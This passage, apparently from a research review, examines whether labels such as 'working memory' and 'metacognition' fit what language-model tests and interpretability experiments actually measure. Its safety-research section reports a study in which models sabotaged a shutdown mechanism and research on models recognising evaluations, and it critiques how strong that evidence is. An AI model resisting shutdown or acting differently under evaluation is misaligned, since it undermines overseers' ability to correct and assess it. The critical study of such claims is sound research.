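α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha was .54, which corresponds to an average correlation of about .16. An alpha of .80, which many psychologists consider good, would require an average correlation of .40.

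Cacioli doesn't regard an alpha of .54 as a weakness. A high alpha would indicate that all six groups measure the same thing, but studies of people suggest that monitoring depends partly on the domain, so someone can be a good judge of their own memory and a poor judge of their own perception. This is a reasonable prediction, and it wasn't derived from the results it explains.

Almost any alpha could have supported the label, because a high value would have suggested a single ability to monitor one's answers and a low value several specialised ones. Sühr and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's view that a good theory should face tests it could easily fail. Cacioli could have said in advance how low an alpha would rule out a common label for the six groups.

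An even better test would have been to check whether a model's withdrawal difference in one group predicts its withdrawal difference in another, after accounting for its accuracy and its general willingness to withdraw. If it did not, models could still be monitoring within each group, but the ranking of models by their average withdrawal difference would be undermined because that average would combine unrelated abilities.

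A high alpha would not have settled the matter either, because a model can answer consistently just by agreeing with everything. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of three models in which a personality questionnaire had good alphas even though the answers did not fit the five traits it was supposed to measure.

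### The same problem in ordinary benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that AI developers use to compare models, have labels too, such as "reasoning" or "safety". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences up to 2024 and had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

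About half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. The reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of realistic tasks, so this figure may be too high. Just over a third compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities, the minimum needed for convergent evidence. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same articles agreed only moderately.

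*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Some of them may be invalid, or their developers may have had different ideas of what the label covers.

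The researchers also tested pairs of benchmarks item by item. They estimated either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each, and checked which better predicted answers they had held back. If one ability predicts the answers as well as two, the scores are not evidence that the benchmarks measure different things.

In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same label. Psychologists have worried about this since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with the same set of methods. If two traits appear related only when both are measured by the same method, the method is probably responsible. Researchers could give models two working-memory tests, digit span and n-back, and two attention tests, each in both multiple-choice and free-response form.

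Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on social stereotypes when they answer questions, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias. BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so a new model could appear less biased than its predecessor only because it is better at reasoning.

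## What evidence from inside the model adds

If a prompt says that Alice starts with 10 points, gains 5, loses 3 and gains 7, a correct answer of 19 doesn't show whether the model kept a running total. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can look there for 12, the running total after the loss.

Researchers first record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They then train a small classifier to work out Alice's total from the activations alone. Such a classifier is usually called a probe, but "decoder" avoids confusion with behavioural probes. If the decoder succeeds on new examples, the activations carry that information, but the model might not use it. To find out, researchers can alter the activations so that they encode 14 instead of 12. A model that relies on the running total should then answer 21, while one that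 adds up the list should still answer 19.

Evidence comes at three levels: what a model does, what information its activations carry, and whether changing that information changes what the model does. Decoding information from activations can't by itself establish a mechanistic claim, because activations carry a lot of information that a model doesn't need. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models encoded linguistic properties irrelevant to their task.

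### What a transformer keeps between tokens

At each token, every layer of a transformer computes new activations from those of the layer below. It also uses the activations of earlier tokens through attention, which gives each of those tokens a weight. The software normally saves earlier activations, but if it discards them, the model will compute the same ones again from the same text.

A transformer's saved activations don't fade the way unrehearsed human memories do, and later text can't change them, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. As long as the text fits in the context window, the activations at "gains 5" are the same whether ten or ten thousand words follow. The model may still fail to use them, for example by giving too much weight to the wrong tokens.

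A transformer also can't replace 15 with 12, as a person does in a memory updating task. It can only compute 12 at a later token and leave the 15 where it was. If each update depends on the one before, each takes at least one layer, so a model with 40 layers could make at most about 40 such updates before it had to write down a total and continue from there. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) distinguishes looking up earlier text, which transformers do very well, from keeping track of a state that changes.

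### Looking up, combining or updating

Hu and Lewis measured attention while models did the 2-back task. Each time a model named the letter from two positions back, they recorded how much attention went to that letter in the prompt. A transformer has many attention "heads", each with its own weights. In Qwen 2 72B, which named the right letter 81% of the time, the highest attention to that letter from any head, averaged over a sequence, was 72%. In Qwen 1.5 14B, which scored 9%, the highest was 39%, and high values were much rarer. This suggests that the better model looked up the letter in the text and did not need to keep an updated list of the last two.

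However, Hu and Lewis did not alter the attention, so their results don't show whether it produced the right answers. The weaker Qwen model was mostly doing the 1-back task, which doesn't require attention to the letter two back. The pattern was also much weaker in another family of models. Llama 3.1 70B had the best 2-back score, at 99%, but none of its attention heads gave more than 9% of their attention to the right letter. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention is enough to explain what a model does.

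Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did intervene. They trained versions of the small models GPT-2 and Pythia to read up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and give the order of the objects after each shuffle. They then took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle and copied activations from the original run into the altered one. This technique, activation patching, shows which activations carry the effect of the first shuffle:

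restoration = (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

Here D measures how strongly the model favours the original sequence's answer over the altered one's. If D is 4 in the original run, −4 in the altered run and 2 after patching, restoration is 6/8, or 0.75, so the copied activations account for most of the difference.

Li and colleagues varied which tokens and layers they copied, which let them compare the models with several possible algorithms. The results fitted an algorithm that combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about seven rounds for 100 shuffles. Applied to Alice's points, this algorithm would compute 10 + 5 = 15 and −3 + 7 = 4, then 15 + 4 = 19, without using the intermediate total of 12. They found no evidence that the models updated the order one shuffle at a time.

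Some models first computed whether the shuffles amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, a shortcut that rules out half of the possible orders. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined whether a model learned this shortcut, and the models that learned it tended to perform less well on longer sequences. Both methods recompute the order from the shuffles instead of updating a stored one. Li and colleagues caution that the models' actual mechanisms are probably more complicated than these algorithms.

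Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested general-purpose language models on a task in ordinary English. The prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, lists changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama 13B, decoders trained on the activations at the final word predicted whether an object was in the box named at the end of the prompt with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). But they identified which box held a mentioned object with less than 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%).

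The model therefore seems to gather information about one box when asked about it, rather than keep a record of all the boxes. The decoders also showed no sign that the model applied the changes to that box one by one in successive layers. This favours recomputing over updating, although simple decoders like these could miss a record stored in a more complicated form.

Tang and colleagues then intervened on the instruction to remove an object, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Decoders could use the activations at either "jar" or "2" to detect that the jar was gone. Erasing this signal at "jar" brought the jar back into the model's answer, but erasing it at "2" did not, so the model didn't seem to use the information at "2".

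A signal attached to "jar" marks the jar as gone without specifying which box it left. This caused no errors in the original test, where each object appeared only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in three new situations. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
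| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the one in Box 0 is removed. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the signal corrected between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two situations. Looking inside the model had revealed a weakness that the existing behavioural test could not detect. Llama's near-perfect result with the peach suggests that it can take the order of events into account, at least in simple cases.

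### A value that is not in the text

In all these tasks, the model can look back at the letters, shuffles or boxes in the prompt. It can't do this in the guessing game by Huang and colleagues, because the prompt doesn't contain the number it is supposed to have chosen. The researchers supplied the model's reply that it had thought of a number, then asked about one number per conversation. If the model has settled on a number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying "yes" to each number should add up to 1.

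If a model had stored a number, the sum would be 1 for every range. For numbers from 1 to 10, the sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came close to 1, at 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20.

This is strong evidence against a stored number that guides the answers, obtained without examining the model's internals. A sum of 1 would be much weaker evidence in favour, because a model with a fixed bias towards saying "yes" only to 7 would also score 1. GPT-4o did favour 7, as people do. The test also can't rule out a number that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the answers. Researchers would need a decoder to find such a number and an intervention to show that it mattered.

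Huang and colleagues also asked models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of a stored object. However, when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still avoided contradictions in only 27.5% of games. Forgetting a hidden object therefore can't explain most of the contradictions. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* describes a similar failure in a game of twenty questions, where Gemini 3 Thinking wrote down a target and then didn't use it.

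In a third test, which resembles a card trick, the model is told to think of four numbers, then rearrange and discard them until two should match. Without written steps, nine of the 11 models with a score succeeded less than 6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded in all 150 attempts. But Huang and colleagues had supplied all the earlier replies, so R1 could have chosen its numbers at the end and worked through the trick then. They reasonably conclude that written reasoning removes the need for a hidden store and is not evidence of one.

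### Changing a model's confidence

The behavioural finding that confidence predicts when a model will decline to answer leaves open whether confidence affects the decision. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They selected 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly. They then calculated

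confidence direction = average activations (strong preference) − average activations (weak preference)

Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations. On 500 other questions, the model declined to answer 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The added confidence did not reflect more knowledge, since accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to 43%.

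The direction affects whether the model declines, but it may not represent confidence alone. The researchers chose the questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the direction may partly encode a preference for answering. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turns confidence into a decision. However, their measure of confidence in this analysis includes the probability of declining, which is very close to the outcome they are trying to explain.

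A second study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), tested when a model forms the confidence it reports. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a question and the model's own answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. Since later text can't affect earlier activations, any evaluation at the line break must have come before the request.

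Steering at the line break changed the rating, but steering at the next token did not. The researchers also replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question on which the model had been less confident. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question did not lower the rating.

The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the final token's attention to the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control. The model seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete, then retrieve that evaluation when it gives a rating. Most ratings didn't change, so information about the answer probably reaches the rating by other routes too.

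Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while the token probabilities explained 10%, so the evaluation also isn't just a copy of those probabilities. These results are better evidence of monitoring than a rating alone, because they identify an internal signal that affects the report.

The result also matters for memory, because Gemma computed something that was not in the text, kept it available and used it later. The transformer architecture evidently allows a model to hold some unwritten values, although Huang and colleagues attribute the failures in their tests to a fundamental limit of that architecture. The models in the guessing game may instead not have learned to do this with a number they were asked to think of.

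### Reporting a planted concept

A model's reports about its internal state are harder to check than its confidence, which can be compared with the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, dealt with this by creating the internal state that the model had to report. The experimenter adds the pattern of activations for a known concept to the model's activations and examines how this affects what the model reports about its state.

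Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. VentureBeat reports that Claude succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and that models often invented details about their experience. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

A 20% success rate could still be meaningful if models rarely reported a planted concept when there was none. In later experiments, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*). Models detected planted concepts best when answering as an assistant, and the researchers attribute the ability largely to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

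When researchers plant a concept in a large open-weight model, the model can sometimes report that something is unusual without being able to identify the concept, and it tends to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". It may be detecting a disturbance without access to its content. Even reliable detection would not show that a model monitors its answers, because noticing an inserted pattern is different from noticing that "Sydney" is the wrong answer for Australia's capital.

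### From a mechanism to a name

Decoding can make a signal look more important than it is. In their study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence even at tokens where steering did not change the rating.

Interventions can mislead too. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but permanently damaging it caused only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits. In language models, when researchers disable attention heads, later components can partly compensate. Researchers therefore can't tell from the size of an effect what a component does, or even how important it normally is. To identify its role, they need to predict which other activations and answers should change and which should not.

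A mechanism found in one task may not apply to another. Li and colleagues left open whether models use the algorithms identified in their study for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues found a different pattern in their box task, and suspect the reason is that the prompt names the objects directly. Models also differ from one another, as Llama's diffuse attention on the n-back task shows. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can stay fairly stable across training and model size even when different components carry it out. A claim about the algorithm may therefore generalise better than one about a particular attention head.

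Even when a mechanism is well established, calling it something like "working memory" requires further argument. Gemma's stored evaluation of its answer has some features of working memory, but the experiments did not test whether the model can update that evaluation or whether it can hold only a limited number of such values.

If any saved activation that a model uses later counts as working memory, every transformer has it by design, so the label can't explain why some models do better than others. A more informative claim would be that one mechanism supports performance on several working memory tests. Researchers could test this by disabling the mechanism and checking whether backward digit span, n-back and running totals all get worse while single-step arithmetic does not.

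## How the labels are used in public claims and how to word them

Most people who hear about a language model's "working memory" never see the prompt, output limit or scoring rule used to produce the score. They interpret the label and the number as they would for a person. Two studies from 2024 gave very different impressions of what models could do.

### An intelligence test and a dementia test

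Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. The test's working memory index draws on digit span, mental arithmetic and a task of sorting mixed letters and numbers. Most of the models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile on this index, equivalent to a score of about 139 where the average is 100.

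For a person, that percentile means outscoring 199 out of every 200 people of the same age who took the test in the same way. But people hear the digits and do the sums without pen and paper, whereas the models received the questions as text. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that converting the test to text sometimes gave models an advantage, because the full context was available to them while answering, but the abstract gives the percentile without this qualification.

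The researchers left out the test's processing speed tasks because they saw no way to follow the standard procedure closely enough for a valid comparison with people. The same objection applies to a digit span test in which the digits stay visible.

Also in 2024, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz reported in the BMJ on giving leading models the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to screen for dementia. According to *DiAbot*, a later paper about a screening chatbot, several models scored below the standard cut-off and showed visuospatial deficits. In a patient, a low score is a reason to look for decline from an earlier level of ability. A model that can't copy a drawing may never have been able to, so the cut-off has no diagnostic meaning for it, even though the phrase "below the cut-off" suggests that something has gone wrong with the model.

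The two studies' results differ less than their labels do. The models that could process images also did badly on the intelligence test's visual problems, scoring between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles. The same model could therefore have led to one headline about an exceptional memory and another about dementia.

### Scorecards for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines many such tests to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of correlations between tests, and each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

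GPT-5 got only 4 of the 10 points for working memory, but it got full marks for text. The text tasks include putting made-up words in alphabetical order and adding a number to a list before reversing it. The six points it lost were for sound, images, video and combinations of these, where one task is to answer questions about a feature film. The total could mislead readers into thinking GPT-5 has trouble keeping track of what people tell it. GPT-4 got no points for visual working memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues report that it could not perceive images, so that zero doesn't measure its memory.

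The working memory score also depends on how the parts are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) converts GPT-5's four sub-scores to percentages: 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for vision and 50 for tasks that mix these. A plain average is 43.8, and the weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose give 40. The re-analysis also uses the geometric mean, which lets a weakness in one area pull down the whole score:

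geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄)^(1/4)

A zero on any task would make this average zero, but the published value is 1.9, which is what the formula gives if 0.0001 replaces the zero. GPT-5's "working memory" score could therefore be 100, 44, 40 or 2 out of 100, depending on which tasks count and how the researchers average them.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to giving all ten abilities equal weight. A system that scored 90% on speed but could not store any new information would still earn 9 points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead, so they recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities. That helps, but readers would still need a breakdown of GPT-5's working memory score.

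Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes claim more than their tests show. They conclude that current systems have critical deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery", although their tests score only what a system can do. They also treat a long context window as a large working memory, but in Wang and Sun's experiments with overwritten values, context window length did not predict how well models found the current value. They attribute GPT-4's poor proofreading partly to "imprecise working memory", despite giving it full marks for working memory with text. Their text tasks may have been too easy to reveal the problem, but in that case the scores don't support the explanation.

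### What DeepMind's framework leaves open

In Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) are more careful about mechanism. They also divide cognition into ten faculties, but state that they are concerned with what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. They define working memory as the ability to manipulate information "internally in service of a goal", for example by doing intermediate calculations. They class it as an executive function because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

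The word "internally" fits poorly with Burnell and colleagues' neutrality about mechanism. A model that writes down a running total doesn't need to hold it internally. They also propose testing whole systems, including any built-in tools. They recognise that this can change what a test measures, since a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet. Written notes raise the same problem for tests of working memory.

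They define metacognitive monitoring as the ability to monitor the state of cognitive processes. It includes estimating whether an answer is correct, noticing errors, judging one's own learning and identifying where information came from. Behavioural probes can test most of these skills. They treat control separately, as Nelson and Narens do.

For comparisons with people, Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to do the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The system's position is then

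percentile = 100 × (people the system outscores / people tested)

This would fix the main flaw in the intelligence-test study. (Galatzer-Levy is an author of both papers.) But equal conditions can make a test uninformative. If people could also see the digits in a digit span test, perhaps 95 out of 100 would get everything right. A model that made one mistake could rank no higher than the 5th percentile, despite an almost perfect score.

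Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among the sources of uncertainty about a score. But if a digit span test measures copying in models and memory in people, more testing of models will only measure their copying more precisely. Before putting models and people on one scale, researchers would need to show that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both, which is called measurement invariance.

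*Measuring progress toward AGI*, DeepMind's public announcement (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists the ten abilities but omits the statement about mechanism. A page by Enterprise DNA, a company that writes about AI for businesses, then told readers that the framework addresses the question "what kind of cognitive machinery does the AI actually have?", which is nearly the opposite of its intended purpose. One company's mistake doesn't show how most readers understood the framework, but a sentence about mechanism in the announcement would have made the mistake easier to avoid.

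### Mental terms in safety research

A misleading label can matter more when it suggests danger. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. In the ape research, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

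One of their modern examples resembles the tests of monitoring. Researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often "know when they are being evaluated". Summerfield and colleagues object that recognising an evaluation in a transcript is different from being aware of one's own situation. A neural network can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Ackerman's delegation game needed to control for visible clues for a similar reason.

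Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental terms can be reasonable descriptions and are often hard to avoid, but they want evidence for whatever each term implies. To call a false statement deception, for example, researchers should show that the model had an accurate representation of the facts when it made the statement. Ordinary grammar makes overstatement easy. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as an agent.

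Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They describe a study in which researchers linked models' sabotage of a shutdown mechanism to self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also re-scored one set of model responses and found that the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the grading and whether borderline scores counted.

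Some people reply that waiting for better evidence could be disastrous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that opponents of regulation used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. They agree that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, documentation and outside evaluation. But they distinguish deciding to act on uncertain evidence from describing that evidence as settled. A simple decision rule makes their point clearer. A safeguard that would fully prevent a loss is worth its cost if

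probability that the danger is real × size of the loss > cost of the safeguard

If a loss would be 100 times the cost of the safeguard that prevents it, the safeguard is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 1%. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that models are scheming can therefore justify the safeguard without claiming that models scheme. Exaggerating the probability would also make it harder to decide which dangers to address first.

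### One result in four wordings

The running-total test by Hou and colleagues shows how quickly people can turn a modest result into an ambitious claim. Each wording in the table needs different evidence.

| Level of claim | Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | "The 18 models averaged 31.7% when told to reply with only a number, and 88.0% when told to write out their steps." | The items, model versions, prompts, output limits and scoring rules |
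| Family of tasks | "These models often lose track of changing quantities unless they write out their steps." | The same pattern with other wordings and subjects, after allowing for mistakes in single steps |
| Construct | "These models have a small working memory." | Closer agreement with other working memory tests than with tests of arithmetic or general ability |
| Mechanism | "These models store a running total internally, and later updates disrupt it." | A decoder that finds the total, and interventions on it that change the answer as predicted |

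The published results fully support the task score. They give some support to the claim about a family of tasks, because an earlier version of the study found that more updates also made items without arithmetic harder. But rewording the prompt changed the models' ranking considerably, so a careful writer would name the tasks and prompts researchers have tried.

The claim about working memory has much less support. Plain arithmetic predicted models' use of software tools at least as well as running totals did, and in CogBattery, digit span and n-back scores were almost unrelated across models. The mechanistic claim has no direct support, because Hou and colleagues scored only the models' replies. Studies of how other models process similar tasks internally mostly found signs that the models recompute from the text. But a mechanistic claim doesn't always require establishing a construct first.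 For example, researchers could discover exactly how a model adds up scores without deciding whether to call any part of the process working memory.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, proposes a rule for choosing labels. Researchers should normally use an operational label that describes the measured behaviour. They may use a label such as "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns" if they argue explicitly that the behaviour plays part of the role that the human trait has in theory. They should use the original human label only when they have shown that the test measures the same thing in models and people.

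In Lin's main example, a researcher wants to study "LLM selfhood" and tests whether a model answers consistently when asked how it would behave. One item asks what it would do first if a user wrote "Tell me about quantum entanglement", which could refer to physics, a philosophical metaphor or a film. The model can say it would choose one meaning, mention several, ask the user or briefly cover them all. Lin calls the measured attribute "self-referential response consistency". If the answers were fairly stable, the researcher would report moderate stability across sessions and paraphrases under the tested conditions, and would not claim that the model has a stable self-concept.

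The new name is clearly better, but this item seems to measure how a model handles ambiguous requests, so "consistency in handling ambiguity" would be more accurate. Such names are awkward, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that familiar words help researchers communicate risks to policymakers and the public. A practical compromise is to use the operational name in the title and main result, and mention the human test when explaining where the idea came from.

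### What to report with the score

A score is hard to interpret unless readers know how the answers were collected and scored. Lin recommends publishing the exact model version, date, settings and prompts, along with the model's unprocessed replies. Readers could then tell, for example, whether a model that scored 0% had failed to track the total or had run out of room for its answer. The date matters because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.

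Researchers should also repeat each test, since a model can answer the same prompt differently even at the settings meant to minimise randomness. Lin suggests continuing until the estimate is precise enough, such as within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The approximate number of runs needed is

n = (1.96 × s / h)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and h is the margin of error for a 95% interval. If s is 0.5 and h is 0.2, about 25 runs are enough. But this gives a precise result only for one model and one prompt. Lin warns against treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from different participants.

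Before interpreting a low score, researchers should check that the model understood the task, for example by asking it to restate the rule or seeing whether its errors fit a different rule, as Hu and Lewis did. If the model did not understand the task, they should say so and leave its score out of any estimate of memory.

Response labels need to be swapped so that each label stands for each answer equally often (counterbalancing), as Hou and colleagues did with the bets in CogBattery. Lin also recommends reordering the options and replacing labels such as "(A)" with "1.", since a result that depends on such details probably does not reflect the construct.

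Models with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of error. Suppose an n-back sequence has 8 matches, 4 lures and 12 other letters. One model detects 70% of the matches but wrongly accepts 45% of the lures and 5% of the other letters. Another detects only 40% of the matches but never gives a false alarm. Both are right 80% of the time, but the first mainly confuses positions, while the second rarely reports a match. Researchers should report errors separately for each type of item.

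Comparing conditions can also change the interpretation of a pass or a failure. Lin describes a study in which models read about someone making a tactless remark and had to say whether the speaker knew the relevant facts. GPT-4 did poorly when asked directly, largely because it tended not to commit to an answer, but did well when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. Llama 2 70B passed the standard version because it answered that the speaker didn't know whatever the story implied, so it failed to distinguish stories implying that the speaker did know.

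Researchers should state in advance what result would make them give up the label. For example, a researcher who calls a running-totals task a working memory test could commit to dropping that name if its scores predict tool use no better than scores on single-step arithmetic do. Researchers should also specify the main prompt and comparison, and disclose any prompts they tried and abandoned. If there is no real effect and a researcher tries 20 independent prompts, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.
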